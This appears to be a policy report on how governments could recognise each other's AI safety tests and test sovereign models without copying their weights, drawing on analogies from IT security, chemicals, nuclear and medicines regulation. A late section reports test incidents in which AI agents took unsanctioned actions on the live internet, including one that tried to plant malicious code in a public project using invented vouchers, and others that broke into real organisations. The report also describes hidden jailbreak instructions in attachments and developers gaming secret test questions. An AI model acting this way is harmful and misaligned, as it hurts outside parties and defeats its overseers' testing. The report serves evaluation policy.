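No public agreement appears to require one safety institute to accept another's results. The nearest proposal comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which suggests that the EU AI Office and the UK institute align how they set and measure risk thresholds, with a view to "mutual risk measurement recognition". Such recognition would cover only measurements, so two authorities could agree that a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks and still disagree about whether anyone should release it.

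*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for private audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The two upper levels are not yet feasible. In a recognition agreement, a government could use a scale like this to specify how strong another country's evidence must be, though the paper's proposal concerns companies and their auditors, not states.

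Agreements between governments have been more modest. Australia and Britain signed a memorandum on AI safety on 25 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia and United Kingdom signed memorandum of understanding* (2026). The Australian Government lists the aims as sharing information and expertise, doing joint research and supporting the Network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute* likewise describes collaboration on best practice and shared research findings. Neither summary mentions accepting the other side's test results, and the Australian institute was still being set up.

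The Network is working on some of what recognition would require. In February 2026 its members agreed on principles on reproducibility, transparency and test objectives, but were still discussing what information to share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). Their later guidance, as the UK AI Security Institute describes it, covers how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings used to run a model and the criteria for scoring it. Governments may have gone further in private, particularly where national security is involved.

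Few countries could issue test results that others would want. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It found that most were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker in evaluation and verification. It calls for countries to coordinate their tests so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. It also cautions against treating its assessment as a ranking. The assessment cannot replace peer review, because public documents reveal little about how well an institute tests.

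### Recognition for software and chemicals

Other fields have had decades to work out who should accept whose work. The five arrangements below differ most in what they leave out.

| Arrangement | Who tests or examines | Who accepts the result | What it leaves out | How members check each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (IT security) | Licensed laboratories, supervised by a national certification body | All members, including those that issue no certificates | Most of the deepest evaluations; members may refuse certificates for classified uses | Issuing members assess one another's certification bodies |
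| OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data (chemicals) | Laboratories that follow agreed methods and record-keeping rules | Regulators in participating countries | Clinical trials, and the decision on whether to allow a chemical | Each state inspects its laboratories, and foreign peers evaluate the inspectors |
| IAEA physical-protection missions (nuclear security) | A visiting team of international experts | The state that asked for the mission, if it chooses | Weapons and military sites | Follow-up missions, again on request |
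| European Medicines Agency opinions (medicines for use outside the EU) | The company runs the trials and the agency assesses the data | National regulators, if they choose | Permission to sell the medicine in any country | Outside regulators and World Health Organization experts can take part |
| Financial Action Task Force (money laundering) | Experts from other governments | The members, who approve a report on each country | Certification of individual banks | Published grades and follow-up reports |

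The Common Criteria arrangement covers products such as firewalls and smart cards. A developer has its product tested by a licensed laboratory, a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and the other member countries accept it. By March 2023, 18 countries were issuing certificates, and membership reached 36 in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The other members, which include Ethiopia, Ukraine and Bangladesh, only accept certificates. Recognition is therefore not entirely mutual, and a country can benefit from the system without running its own testing programme.

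Before a country can issue certificates that other members recognise, experts from other issuing countries watch its certification body at work, and they return periodically. Safety institutes would probably also need peer review before recognition, since a government has little reason to accept a foreign institute's results if it has never seen how the institute works. South Korea's institute, for example, would have to show its partners far more than it has published so far.

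The exception for classified uses would matter a lot for sovereign models. A government could accept a foreign test of a model that its schools use but refuse to rely on the same test for a model on a defence network. The arrangement's time limit is far too long for AI. Since June 2019, certificates have moved to an archive after five years, but a developer can alter a model or its safeguards within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once an important assumption behind them no longer holds.

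France and Germany have a smaller version, in which ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, and its German counterpart recognise certain of each other's security certificates. Both schemes limit the evaluation to a fixed time. The two sides commit to keeping their levels of assurance comparable and to settling differences through open discussion. Two safety institutes could start similarly, with a short test on which each spends the same number of days. That would limit the differences in effort that affected the Network's scores in 2024. But a real attacker has no fixed time limit, so the result would be a minimum estimate of what one could achieve.

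The OECD's system for chemicals, which dates from 1981, separates evidence from judgement more cleanly. If a laboratory in one participating country follows the agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice, regulators in the others must accept its data. They can still draw their own conclusions, so one country can ban a pesticide that another allows on the basis of the same study. Governments could share a measured success rate for an AI model in the same way. Countries outside the OECD can also take part. India and Singapore joined after foreign experts examined how they supervise their laboratories.

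Good laboratory practice is largely about records. An inspector should be able to reconstruct a study from what the laboratory kept, even years later. An AI institute could meet a similar standard by storing its prompts, settings and full transcripts. Agreed methods are harder to copy. Chemists have standard ways to measure how toxic a substance is to fish, but safety institutes are still working out how to measure a model's full ability.

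### Peer review for nuclear sites and money laundering

The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service is the least demanding of the five. A government that wants advice on guarding its nuclear material asks for a mission. A team of foreign specialists reviews the country's laws and procedures, usually visits a site, and writes a confidential report with recommendations. The host decides whether to publish the report and whether to follow it.

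Even nuclear-armed states have accepted these visits. The United States hosted one in 2013, and the team visited a research reactor run by NIST, now the parent agency of the American AI institute. Washington could allow this because the mission covered civilian material, not weapons. An owner state could similarly let visitors study how it tests its public-service model but keep them away from one built for its security agencies.

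Peer reviewers visiting a safety institute could check whether its testers get a model early enough to change anything, whether their records are complete, how they protect dangerous findings and who can overrule the testers. The reviewers could also watch a test on an open-weight model. They would not learn from any of this how dangerous the closed national model is, and if their report stayed secret, other governments would learn only that a visit took place.

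This might be the only option open to rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and verification research than on evaluations. A Chinese team that discussed record-keeping with an American institute would learn less of value than one that examined an American model, though security agencies on both sides might still object to the visit.

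The Financial Action Task Force is much tougher. Experts from member governments examine how a country fights money laundering, the members discuss the findings, and the organisation publishes a report. The report grades the country's rules and, separately, how well the system works in practice, measured against 11 outcomes, so a country with the right laws can still do badly. States with serious weaknesses can end up on a "grey" or "black" list, and foreign banks then treat customers from those states with more suspicion.

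Trager and colleagues took their idea of checking outcomes from here. For a safety institute, a useful outcome would be how often outsiders later found a serious flaw in a model it had passed. An institute with good procedures on paper but a poor record of finding faults would get a lower grade. Other countries would learn much more from published grades than from a confidential mission, and a government that neglects testing would have a reason to improve. But the grades would also embarrass governments, so few owner states are likely to volunteer for them first. A confidential review followed by a public one some years later would be easier to accept.

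### Reliance on the European Medicines Agency

The closest parallel for a state without its own evaluator comes from medicine. Under a procedure created in 2004, the European Medicines Agency, working with the World Health Organization, can assess medicines intended for patients outside the EU. The agency gives a scientific opinion, and regulators in the countries concerned decide how to use it.

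GSK's malaria vaccine Mosquirix went through this procedure. The agency gave a favourable opinion in July 2015. The World Health Organization then advised trying the vaccine in pilot programmes before wider use, and Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began vaccinating under those programmes in 2019. African regulators could thus use the European assessment without being bound by it or its timetable.

The agency examined data from the company's trials rather than testing the vaccine itself. A safety institute could similarly read a developer's test plans, transcripts and results without access to the model, which would suit a secretive owner state and cost little. But the institute might not notice what the developer had failed to test. Medicines agencies face that risk too, but they have agreed rules for trials and can inspect trial sites and refuse approval. Safety institutes have little of this, so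 an owner state that wants to know what its model can do would do better to ask for a test.

### A state with a model and no evaluator

A country's digital ministry might pay a local company to build a closed model for public services and want to release it in six months. If the country has no safety institute, the ministry might ask a capable foreign one for help. The state would then rely on that institute's assessment and, unlike a state in the medicines procedure, would also have to give one foreign tester access to its model.

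The ministry and the company should make the request together if the company holds the weights. They would describe who will use the model, in which languages and with what tools. The institute could begin with a few days of ordinary queries. If the model was much weaker than open-weight models that anyone can download, a long search for dangerous abilities would not be worth the time, and the institute could concentrate on how well the safeguards work in the local language.

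Before a fuller test, the two governments would agree on the exact version of the model, the kind of access, the dates, the subjects and the people allowed to take part. They would also agree on what happens if the testers find something urgent. Either side could stop the work, but the ministry shouldn't be able to end an awkward test quietly and look for a more lenient institute. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to stop AI companies shopping around for favourable auditors, and a government with a national project to protect might be tempted to do the same. The agreement could require both sides to record that a test had started and, if it ended early, why.

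During the test, local staff would judge answers in their own language, and the foreign specialists would handle the tasks on weapons and advanced hacking. The company would then see a draft of the report and could correct factual errors, but the testers would decide the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same division for private audits. The final report would name the model version and settings tested and list the changes that would make its findings out of date. For example, if the company later connected the model to a payments system, the findings on fraud would no longer hold, but those on biology might.

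The ministry would decide, as national regulators do after a European opinion on a medicine. It could release, delay or restrict the model, or ignore the report. Another country thinking of using the model could ask to see the findings and choose whether to rely on them.

Someone has to pay for the testing, and in similar schemes it is often the company being assessed. Developers usually pay under the Common Criteria, and companies pay fees to the European Medicines Agency. The usual worry is that an assessor that depends on such fees will try to please its customers. A government institute with its own budget is less exposed to this than a private auditor, but the ministry could reduce the risk further by putting a fixed sum in the model's budget and paying it in advance, whatever the result. Six testers working for two months (one person-year) would cost £145,000 in salary at the highest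 rate the UK institute pays below its senior leaders, plus computing, travel and overheads. A state that can afford a national model can afford this, though a poorer one might need help. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation they propose could monitor companies for states that cannot do it themselves, with the home state still imposing any penalties.

The position on liability is less favourable to the owner state. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that a Common Criteria certificate is not an endorsement or warranty from the Canadian issuer or any other body that recognises it. A safety institute would surely insist on a similar disclaimer. If a criminal used the released model in an attack that the testers had thought it couldn't carry out, the victims could seek compensation from the developer or perhaps from the state that released it, depending on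 local law, but would be unlikely to get it from the institute. Third countries that relied on the report would have no claim against the institute either.

The institute could fairly be held responsible for things it controls, such as a leaked report or a stolen password. Suing a foreign government in a national court is difficult because states generally have immunity, so the agreement would need its own remedy, such as arbitration with a cap on compensation. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided that they follow established practice and that victims can still hold someone responsible. A testing agreement between governments could adopt the same conditions.

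### Spare capacity and lasting dependence

Funding would not be enough to secure experienced testers, and few institutes have any to spare. The UK institute has roughly 100 employees, many of whom do other work, and four such requests at once would occupy about a quarter of its staff. It would also have to explain why it was testing a modest foreign model before a more dangerous American one. A small country's request could easily be given the lowest priority every time.

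Recognition should ease the shortage, because one good test could then serve many governments. Private laboratories, which do the testing under the Common Criteria, could also help. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors, supervised by an "auditor of auditors". But private firms rarely have the classified knowledge of weapons that makes a government institute useful, and an owner state might trust them even less with its model.

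Several countries could also split the work of answering a request. After the International Civil Aviation Organization audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. A state that owns a sensitive model, however, would want fewer helpers.

An arrangement like this can also lose its testers. Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in October 2019 because its cyber security agency saw limited demand from developers and no longer thought a national scheme was a good use of resources. New Zealand gave up its issuing role two years later. Both still accept other countries' certificates. Each decision was reasonable for the country that made it, but if enough safety institutes reasoned the same way, hardly any would be left to produce results for the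 others to recognise.

Recipients may never build an institute of their own. Between June 2017 and September 2019, Ethiopia, Poland, Indonesia and Slovakia joined the Common Criteria arrangement only to accept certificates, not to issue them. Poland began issuing them in February 2023, but by the end of 2025 the arrangement had announced no such step for the other three. The sample is small, and a country may have good reasons to leave the testing of firewalls to others, but Poland's case shows that a recipient can become an issuer in about four years. Safety institutes could copy the Common Criteria's procedure for the change, which sets how long a country must wait.

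A state that built its own model to depend less on foreigners would find it awkward to rely permanently on foreign testers. It would still be less dependent than if it used a foreign model, because if the testers stopped coming, its own model would keep running and the state would lose only their warning about the next version.

Adan and colleagues worry that help of this kind prolongs dependence, and they argue that long-term funding for a permanent institution is the answer. All twelve African projects they studied ran on temporary resources. Their cases also suggest that getting started need not take much computing power. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours on advanced processors for a speech recognition study that it designed and controlled itself. Tests for dangerous abilities need far more, but a state that owns a model has already bought or rented the computers to train it and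 can set some aside for testing.

The ministry in the example could therefore write training for its own staff into the agreement. It might second three people to the foreign institute before the first test and have them run one part of that test under supervision. They could take over the hacking tests for the next version and the safeguards tests after that. The foreign institute would keep the weapons work for longer, because that knowledge is the hardest to pass on. In the other areas, it would move from testing the model to reviewing how the new institute tests it.

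## Can a foreign institute test a model without being able to copy it?

A foreign institute can measure most of a model's dangerous abilities while the weights stay in the owner state. This matters because the owner state may worry that letting the institute in will leave the institute's government with a copy. Nobody has publicly tried such testing on a sovereign model, so the evidence comes from privately built American models, a few small technical trials and researchers' proposals.

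### What could leak

The weights are the most valuable thing a tester could take. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. Running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Someone who stole the weights would avoid nearly all the expense and could use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

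A tester who never sees the weights could still collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them. The American accusation against Moonshot AI was that it had trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable.

Testers could also learn how the developer built the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Such techniques are often simple enough to pass on in a conversation or read off someone's screen. The experts they consulted thought even weak adversaries could exploit careless staff.

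The tester also has secrets to protect, because its questions about weapons may contain classified knowledge. A developer that saw them could also train the model to do well on those questions alone. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected the official emissions test and ran cleaner during it. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place.

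Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict as an overlap between what one side needs and what the other wants to keep private. If the evaluator needs something the model's owner wants to hide, and the owner also needs something the evaluator wants to hide, they have a mutual privacy problem. Korea's cybersecurity model would probably create one. A foreign institute would need the version without safeguards, which the ministry would want to protect. The ministry would want to watch the testers to make sure they kept to the agreed limits, and it would then see their attack methods.

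### How well developers protect weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, many of them from AI companies and national security agencies, and defined five levels of security for weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures a visiting tester would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
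| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard; limits on queries per account |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; no personal devices near the machines |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision for everyone |

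In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet reach level 5, and practice may not have moved very far since. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 or settling into level 3, and that a few had started on level 4. The companies don't publish their levels. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a research programme on protecting weights without making models slower or less available, so the problem is evidently still open. National developers mostly have smaller budgets and are unlikely to be ahead.

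These levels weaken the case for refusing testers. If a developer is at level 3, a leading intelligence service could probably steal the weights without sending anyone to test the model. Keeping the institute out would close only one route, and perhaps not the easiest. But testers could make a theft easier if they brought in devices, received passwords or learned the network's layout. An owner state would be wise to reach level 3 before letting foreigners do more than query the model, because that is the first level meant to stop insiders, and a visiting tester is in effect an insider.

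### What a cap on outgoing data achieves

The weights of a large model take up far more space than the text it produces in a test. Korea's competition models range up to one trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights of a model that size fill 2 terabytes.

Suppose an institute gives the model 1,000 tasks with ten attempts at each, and each attempt produces 20,000 tokens. That makes 200 million tokens, or 150 million words at RAND's ratio of three words to four tokens. At about six bytes per English word, the text comes to 0.9 gigabytes, and the weights are about 2,200 times as large.

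The owner state could therefore run a separate copy of the model for the test and let no more than 100 megabytes a day leave the building. The institute would have all its transcripts after nine days. A thief who used the whole allowance to send out the weights would need about 55 years. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would give the thief a rougher copy in just under 14 years.

The cap works much less well on a public service. A million users who each received 2,000 words a day would together draw 12 gigabytes daily, and a cap high enough to allow that would let a thief take the weights in about five and a half months. The cap must also cover every way out of the building, because a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

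A cap of this size would also restrict testers who study the model's internals. If the model had 100 layers and each produced 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, a full record would take 3.2 megabytes per token. Testers could take out records for only about 31 tokens a day, so they would have to do the analysis inside and leave with their conclusions.

None of this prevents imitation, because the transcripts the institute needs as evidence are also training material. The 0.9 gigabytes contain 10,000 complete attempts. If the institute's government trained its own model on the successful ones, that model might acquire some of the skill the owner state wanted to protect. The imitation would be partial, limited to what the tests covered, and the government would need a good model to start from. RAND recommends limiting queries per account, but a limit strict enough to prevent imitation might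 leave too few attempts for a reliable result.

The owner state could also let testers read the transcripts on its computers and take away only the scores. Ten thousand passes and fails fit into 10 kilobytes. But nobody in the testers' own country could then check the scoring. In the Network's 2024 exercise, the institutes traced the fault in Singapore's maths score by reading transcripts together. The owner state could reduce this problem by storing the transcripts and letting a second team read them if anyone disputed the result.

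Such precautions achieve little if a model is already on sale, because any customer can collect its answers. They matter for unreleased models and for versions with the safeguards turned off.

### Queries to servers the owner state controls

Outside testers of closed models, including the largest American ones, mostly work by sending queries over a connection that the developer runs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that developers can provide more than answers over such a connection. They can switch off safeguards, let testers fine-tune the model, or show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token.

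With those probabilities, testers need fewer repeated runs to get a reliable result, but they can also work out parts of the model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. Bucknall and colleagues think a legal agreement could deal with this risk. An owner state could also release the probabilities only for tests that need them.

Queries protect the tester much less well, because the tester can't check whether a developer keeps a promise not to record the questions. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one. A safety institute would probably hold back its classified questions too, so testing by query would leave out some of the most sensitive questions about weapons, even though the model could easily answer them over the connection.

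An agent under test may also reveal information about the tester. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an open-source agent in one of its isolated environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. If the model runs on the owner state's servers, whatever the agent finds out passes through those servers.

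The tester also can't be sure which model is answering. A developer could present a cautious version for the test and release a different one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which reveals nothing about the design. The developer could still lie about which version is being tested, but that would be a specific false statement that an insider could expose. Finally, a tester can't follow the model's internal calculations through ordinary queries unless the developer builds an interface for it.

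### Foreign staff at a secure site

The owner state could instead bring the testers to the model. They would work in a government building, at terminals the owner state supplied, on a network with no outside connection. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards other industries already use for such visits, including escorts, background checks, accounts that expire automatically and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

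Of the four arrangements, this one allows the widest range of tests on a large model. Visitors could fine-tune the model, follow its calculations and look for signs that it recognises a test, all without taking the weights away. But they would learn a good deal about the model's design, and searching them as they left would not stop them taking that knowledge home. They would also talk to the engineers, who might let something slip. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to deal with outside testers. They mean it to save staff time, but it would also reduce the number of these conversations.

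The arrangement would expose the tester's own secrets, because the owner state would control the building, the terminals and possibly the cameras. A British specialist would be very unlikely to type classified questions about weapons into a Korean government computer. This rules out tests based on material that the tester's government will not share with the owner state. Long tests would also be expensive, because specialists would have to spend weeks abroad.

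No foreign safety institute is publicly known to have tested a large model this way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspections of AI developers, which would include interviews, document audits and possibly code reviews. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators with access to a leading model's weights tend to be people with deep ties to the developer, such as its employees.

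### A sealed environment that hides each side's secrets

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues explain how two parties that distrust each other could use one for a test:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate, so that anyone can check whether a signature comes from a genuine chip.
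2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it.
3. The chip signs a fingerprint of all the software in the enclave. The model's owner and the tester each compare it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to.
4. If the fingerprints match, the owner sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
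5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

If either side wants to hide part of its code, that part may use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

The UK institute tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the test ran in under two hours. The model was GPT-2, which was five years old and public, and the testers used only five biology questions from a public set. The trial showed that the steps worked together, but there were no secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues add that the testers could see the model's architecture.

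In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a trial in which Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights it keeps private. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. A foreign government's institute thus tested a closed American model without receiving the weights and, if the protections held, without showing Google its prompts. In a second test, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions that no model had processed before.

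Those protections depended on Google more than the design intends. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the testers could not inspect all of it, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. Google staff also co-wrote the paper, which mentions no attempt by outsiders to break the protections. Two governments would want someone other than Google to check all of this.

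The trial used a single Nvidia processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A one-trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 of these just to hold its weights, and Korea's planned frontier model, at 2 to 10 trillion, would need 50 to 250. Processors with more memory would reduce the number, but the enclave would still have to extend securely across many machines, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step. They put the loss of computing speed at under 5 percent and say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than the hardware does.

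Enclaves also suit some pairs of countries better than others. The protection fails if the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer work together against a user, and the main manufacturers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American. If the American institute tested a South Korean model in an enclave, the South Korean government would have to believe that the American government could not get the manufacturer's help. A British test of the same model would raise less suspicion, because neither government controls the manufacturer. The two countries could also ask a third to run the machine. Bucknall and colleagues propose a similar arrangement without special chips, in which a neutral intermediary sees the whole test and tells each side only what it may know. The state that owns the model would then have to trust one more party with it.

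An enclave works best for a fixed list of questions. Both sides approve the code in advance, so testers cannot easily follow up on a surprising answer. Agents that need the internet could not be tested in an enclave. Neither trial included fine-tuning or a study of the model's internals. Better versions may follow, since NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect developers and data owners.

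### Cryptographic proof that a test took place

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The owner state would first publish a short code, called a commitment, that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. It would then run an agreed test and produce a proof that the model with those weights gave the stated answers. The foreign institute could check the proof on its own computers, and neither side would have to trust a chip manufacturer.

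This arrangement protects the weights the most but the tester the least. Both proposals that Bucknall and colleagues examined assume that the model's owner can see the whole audit. The proof also covers only the calculation. If the owner state used poor prompts and allowed too few attempts, it could produce a valid proof of a misleadingly low score. The institute would have to fix the elicitation method in advance and could not explore.

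Producing such a proof takes much more computing than running the model. Charnock and colleagues think the technique must become more efficient before anyone can rely on it for very large calculations, and no safety institute appears to have used it on a large model. For now, it is more promising for the smaller task of confirming that the model a government released is the one the institute tested, though Bucknall and colleagues expect even that to take time.

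### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026 the UK institute found that a model under test could itself harm outsiders, whereas people debating weights assume that the danger comes from the testers. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

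In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. The access was meant to let them download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse and had not told the agents what was forbidden online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, though agents misbehaved in other runs too. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it on 28 July. AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour.

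Private testers had similar trouble. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which a model mistakenly had internet access. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, which the model broke into. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. An accident in one laboratory can therefore cause other testers to lose access.

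If a foreign institute tests by query, the model runs in the owner state, but the agent's tools usually run on the institute's computers. If the agent attacked a hospital in a third country, the attack would seem to come from the institute. If the test took place at a secure site, the attack would seem to come from the owner state's government, and the victim's government might take it for a deliberate operation. Whoever controls the internet connection should be responsible for what passes through it, because they can cut it off. The owner state should share responsibility if it knew that its model behaved this way and did not warn the testers.

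A network with no outbound connections would prevent both theft of the weights and attacks on outsiders. It would make some tests less realistic, but testers could preload the tools an agent is likely to need. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case and to monitor tests as they run. In October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

Two governments would also need to agree on how quickly they tell each other about an accident. AISI found the problem on 28 July, and OpenAI says it heard six days later, on 3 August. That would be a long wait for a ministry whose own security model had attacked somebody. OpenAI is reviewing its rules for outside testers, including who approves internet access, how testers handle passwords and when a test must stop. A testing agreement between states could cover the same points and let either side halt a run immediately.

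### Which tests can leave the weights at home

| Test | Arrangement | What the owner state still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of weapons or hacking | Queries, or a sealed environment if the questions are secret | The model's answers |
| Attacks on safeguards | Queries | Weaknesses in the safeguards |
| Long hacking tasks | Queries to a safeguards-off version, with the agent's tools on an isolated network | A working attack tool for the length of the test, and transcripts that could train an imitation |
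| Fine-tuning | An interface the owner state runs, or a secure site | How easily the refusals come off |
| Study of the model's internals | Secure site | Details of design |

A foreign institute could do all of this without copying the weights, and developers already let testers do most of it by querying the model. But the institute could not yet put secret questions to a trillion-parameter model unless it trusted the owner state not to read them or obtained the weights. An owner state would almost certainly refuse to hand over the weights, so the institute would have to use questions it could safely reveal. For Korea's security model, these could be hacking tasks written for the test, which Korean staff could see without learning anything about British or American weapons research.

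## Who sees the findings: intelligence services, the public and national prestige

A secure test keeps the weights in the owner state, but the testers still leave with what they learned. Their government might use that knowledge against the owner state. If the findings become public, they might also embarrass ministers who promised a world-class model. There is no public record of either problem in a foreign test of a sovereign model, so the evidence comes from British rules on software flaws, tests of private American models, a Chinese company's telecoms equipment and Korea's national competition.

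### What an intelligence service could do with a finding

A working jailbreak would let a foreign agency misuse a model that officials rely on. Korean civil servants use Solar Pro 4 on a closed network, with access to administrative documents. An outsider couldn't prompt the model directly, but could hide a jailbreak in an attachment that an official might ask it to summarise. The Network's 2025 tests of agents included hidden instructions of this kind. A jailbreak loses most of its value once the developer fixes it.

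A record of what a model can and cannot do in an attack stays useful for longer. Naver Cloud is building its part of Korea's security model to detect and block intrusions. If foreign testers recorded which intrusions it missed, their notes would show how to get past the defences of every organisation that relied on it. The Korean ministry would also want those notes, because the developers need them to improve the model.

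The testers would also learn how advanced the owner state's AI was. CAISI's estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones reveal little that is secret, because anyone can download the weights. An estimate for a closed model would be more sensitive. Washington could use it to judge whether a country was catching up, and perhaps to decide whether to keep selling that country advanced processors, which Korea's frontier programme, for example, needs. This is speculation, as there is no public sign that a government has used a safety test in this way.

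### From the British institute to GCHQ

A finding by Britain's AI Security Institute could reach the country's intelligence services without any spying. The institute is a directorate of the science ministry, but when the government renamed it in February 2025, it announced that the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and "the national security community", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The NCSC, which helps organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks, is part of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in spring 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, according to The Indian Express.

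The AI Security Institute explains in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its safeguards team both helps developers strengthen their systems and helps governments understand the risks. In October 2026 the institute was working with the US government on the latest models, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. An owner state that admitted British testers would therefore want to know whether American officials would see the results.

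The owner state would find it hard to admit the institute but keep the security agencies out altogether, because the agencies' knowledge of weapons and hacking is much of the reason to invite the institute. It could more realistically limit what the testers pass on, for example by letting them ask a GCHQ specialist a question without naming the model they are testing.

### When Britain keeps a flaw secret

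Britain has published rules for a closely related decision, whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw in its product. "We do not disclose every vulnerability we find," GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in 2018 in *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*. They sometimes keep a flaw secret and use it to gather intelligence.

In the Equities Process, a technical panel and then GCHQ's Equity Board consider each flaw. They ask whether there are other ways to reduce the danger, how much intelligence the flaw could provide, and what risk secrecy would create for the UK and its allies. The default is to tell the manufacturer, and officials review each decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. The board's chair usually comes from the NCSC, according to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's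 report for 2019. The head of the NCSC chairs another committee that checks the process and can take over difficult decisions. Exceptional cases can go to the Foreign Secretary.

It isn't clear whether these rules would apply to the findings of an AI test. *The Equities Process*, from IPCO, the office that oversees Britain's surveillance powers, defines an "equity" as a vulnerability known to GCHQ. If a Korean model found a flaw in a widely used program during a British test, that flaw would seem to qualify as an equity once GCHQ learned of it. A jailbreak of the Korean model itself is harder to classify.

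There is some reason to think British officials would normally want the developer to know about a jailbreak. The NCSC and the institute have both supported schemes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to report ways around their safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But those schemes cover commercial models that many British people use, and Britain would have less to lose by staying silent about a model that only Korean ministries use.

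Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells people who report flaws to it that "anything reported to us is exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed", as the journalist Kevin Townsend reported. A state that owns a model could ask for a testing agreement that extends this promise to everything the testers find and binds GCHQ as well as the institute.

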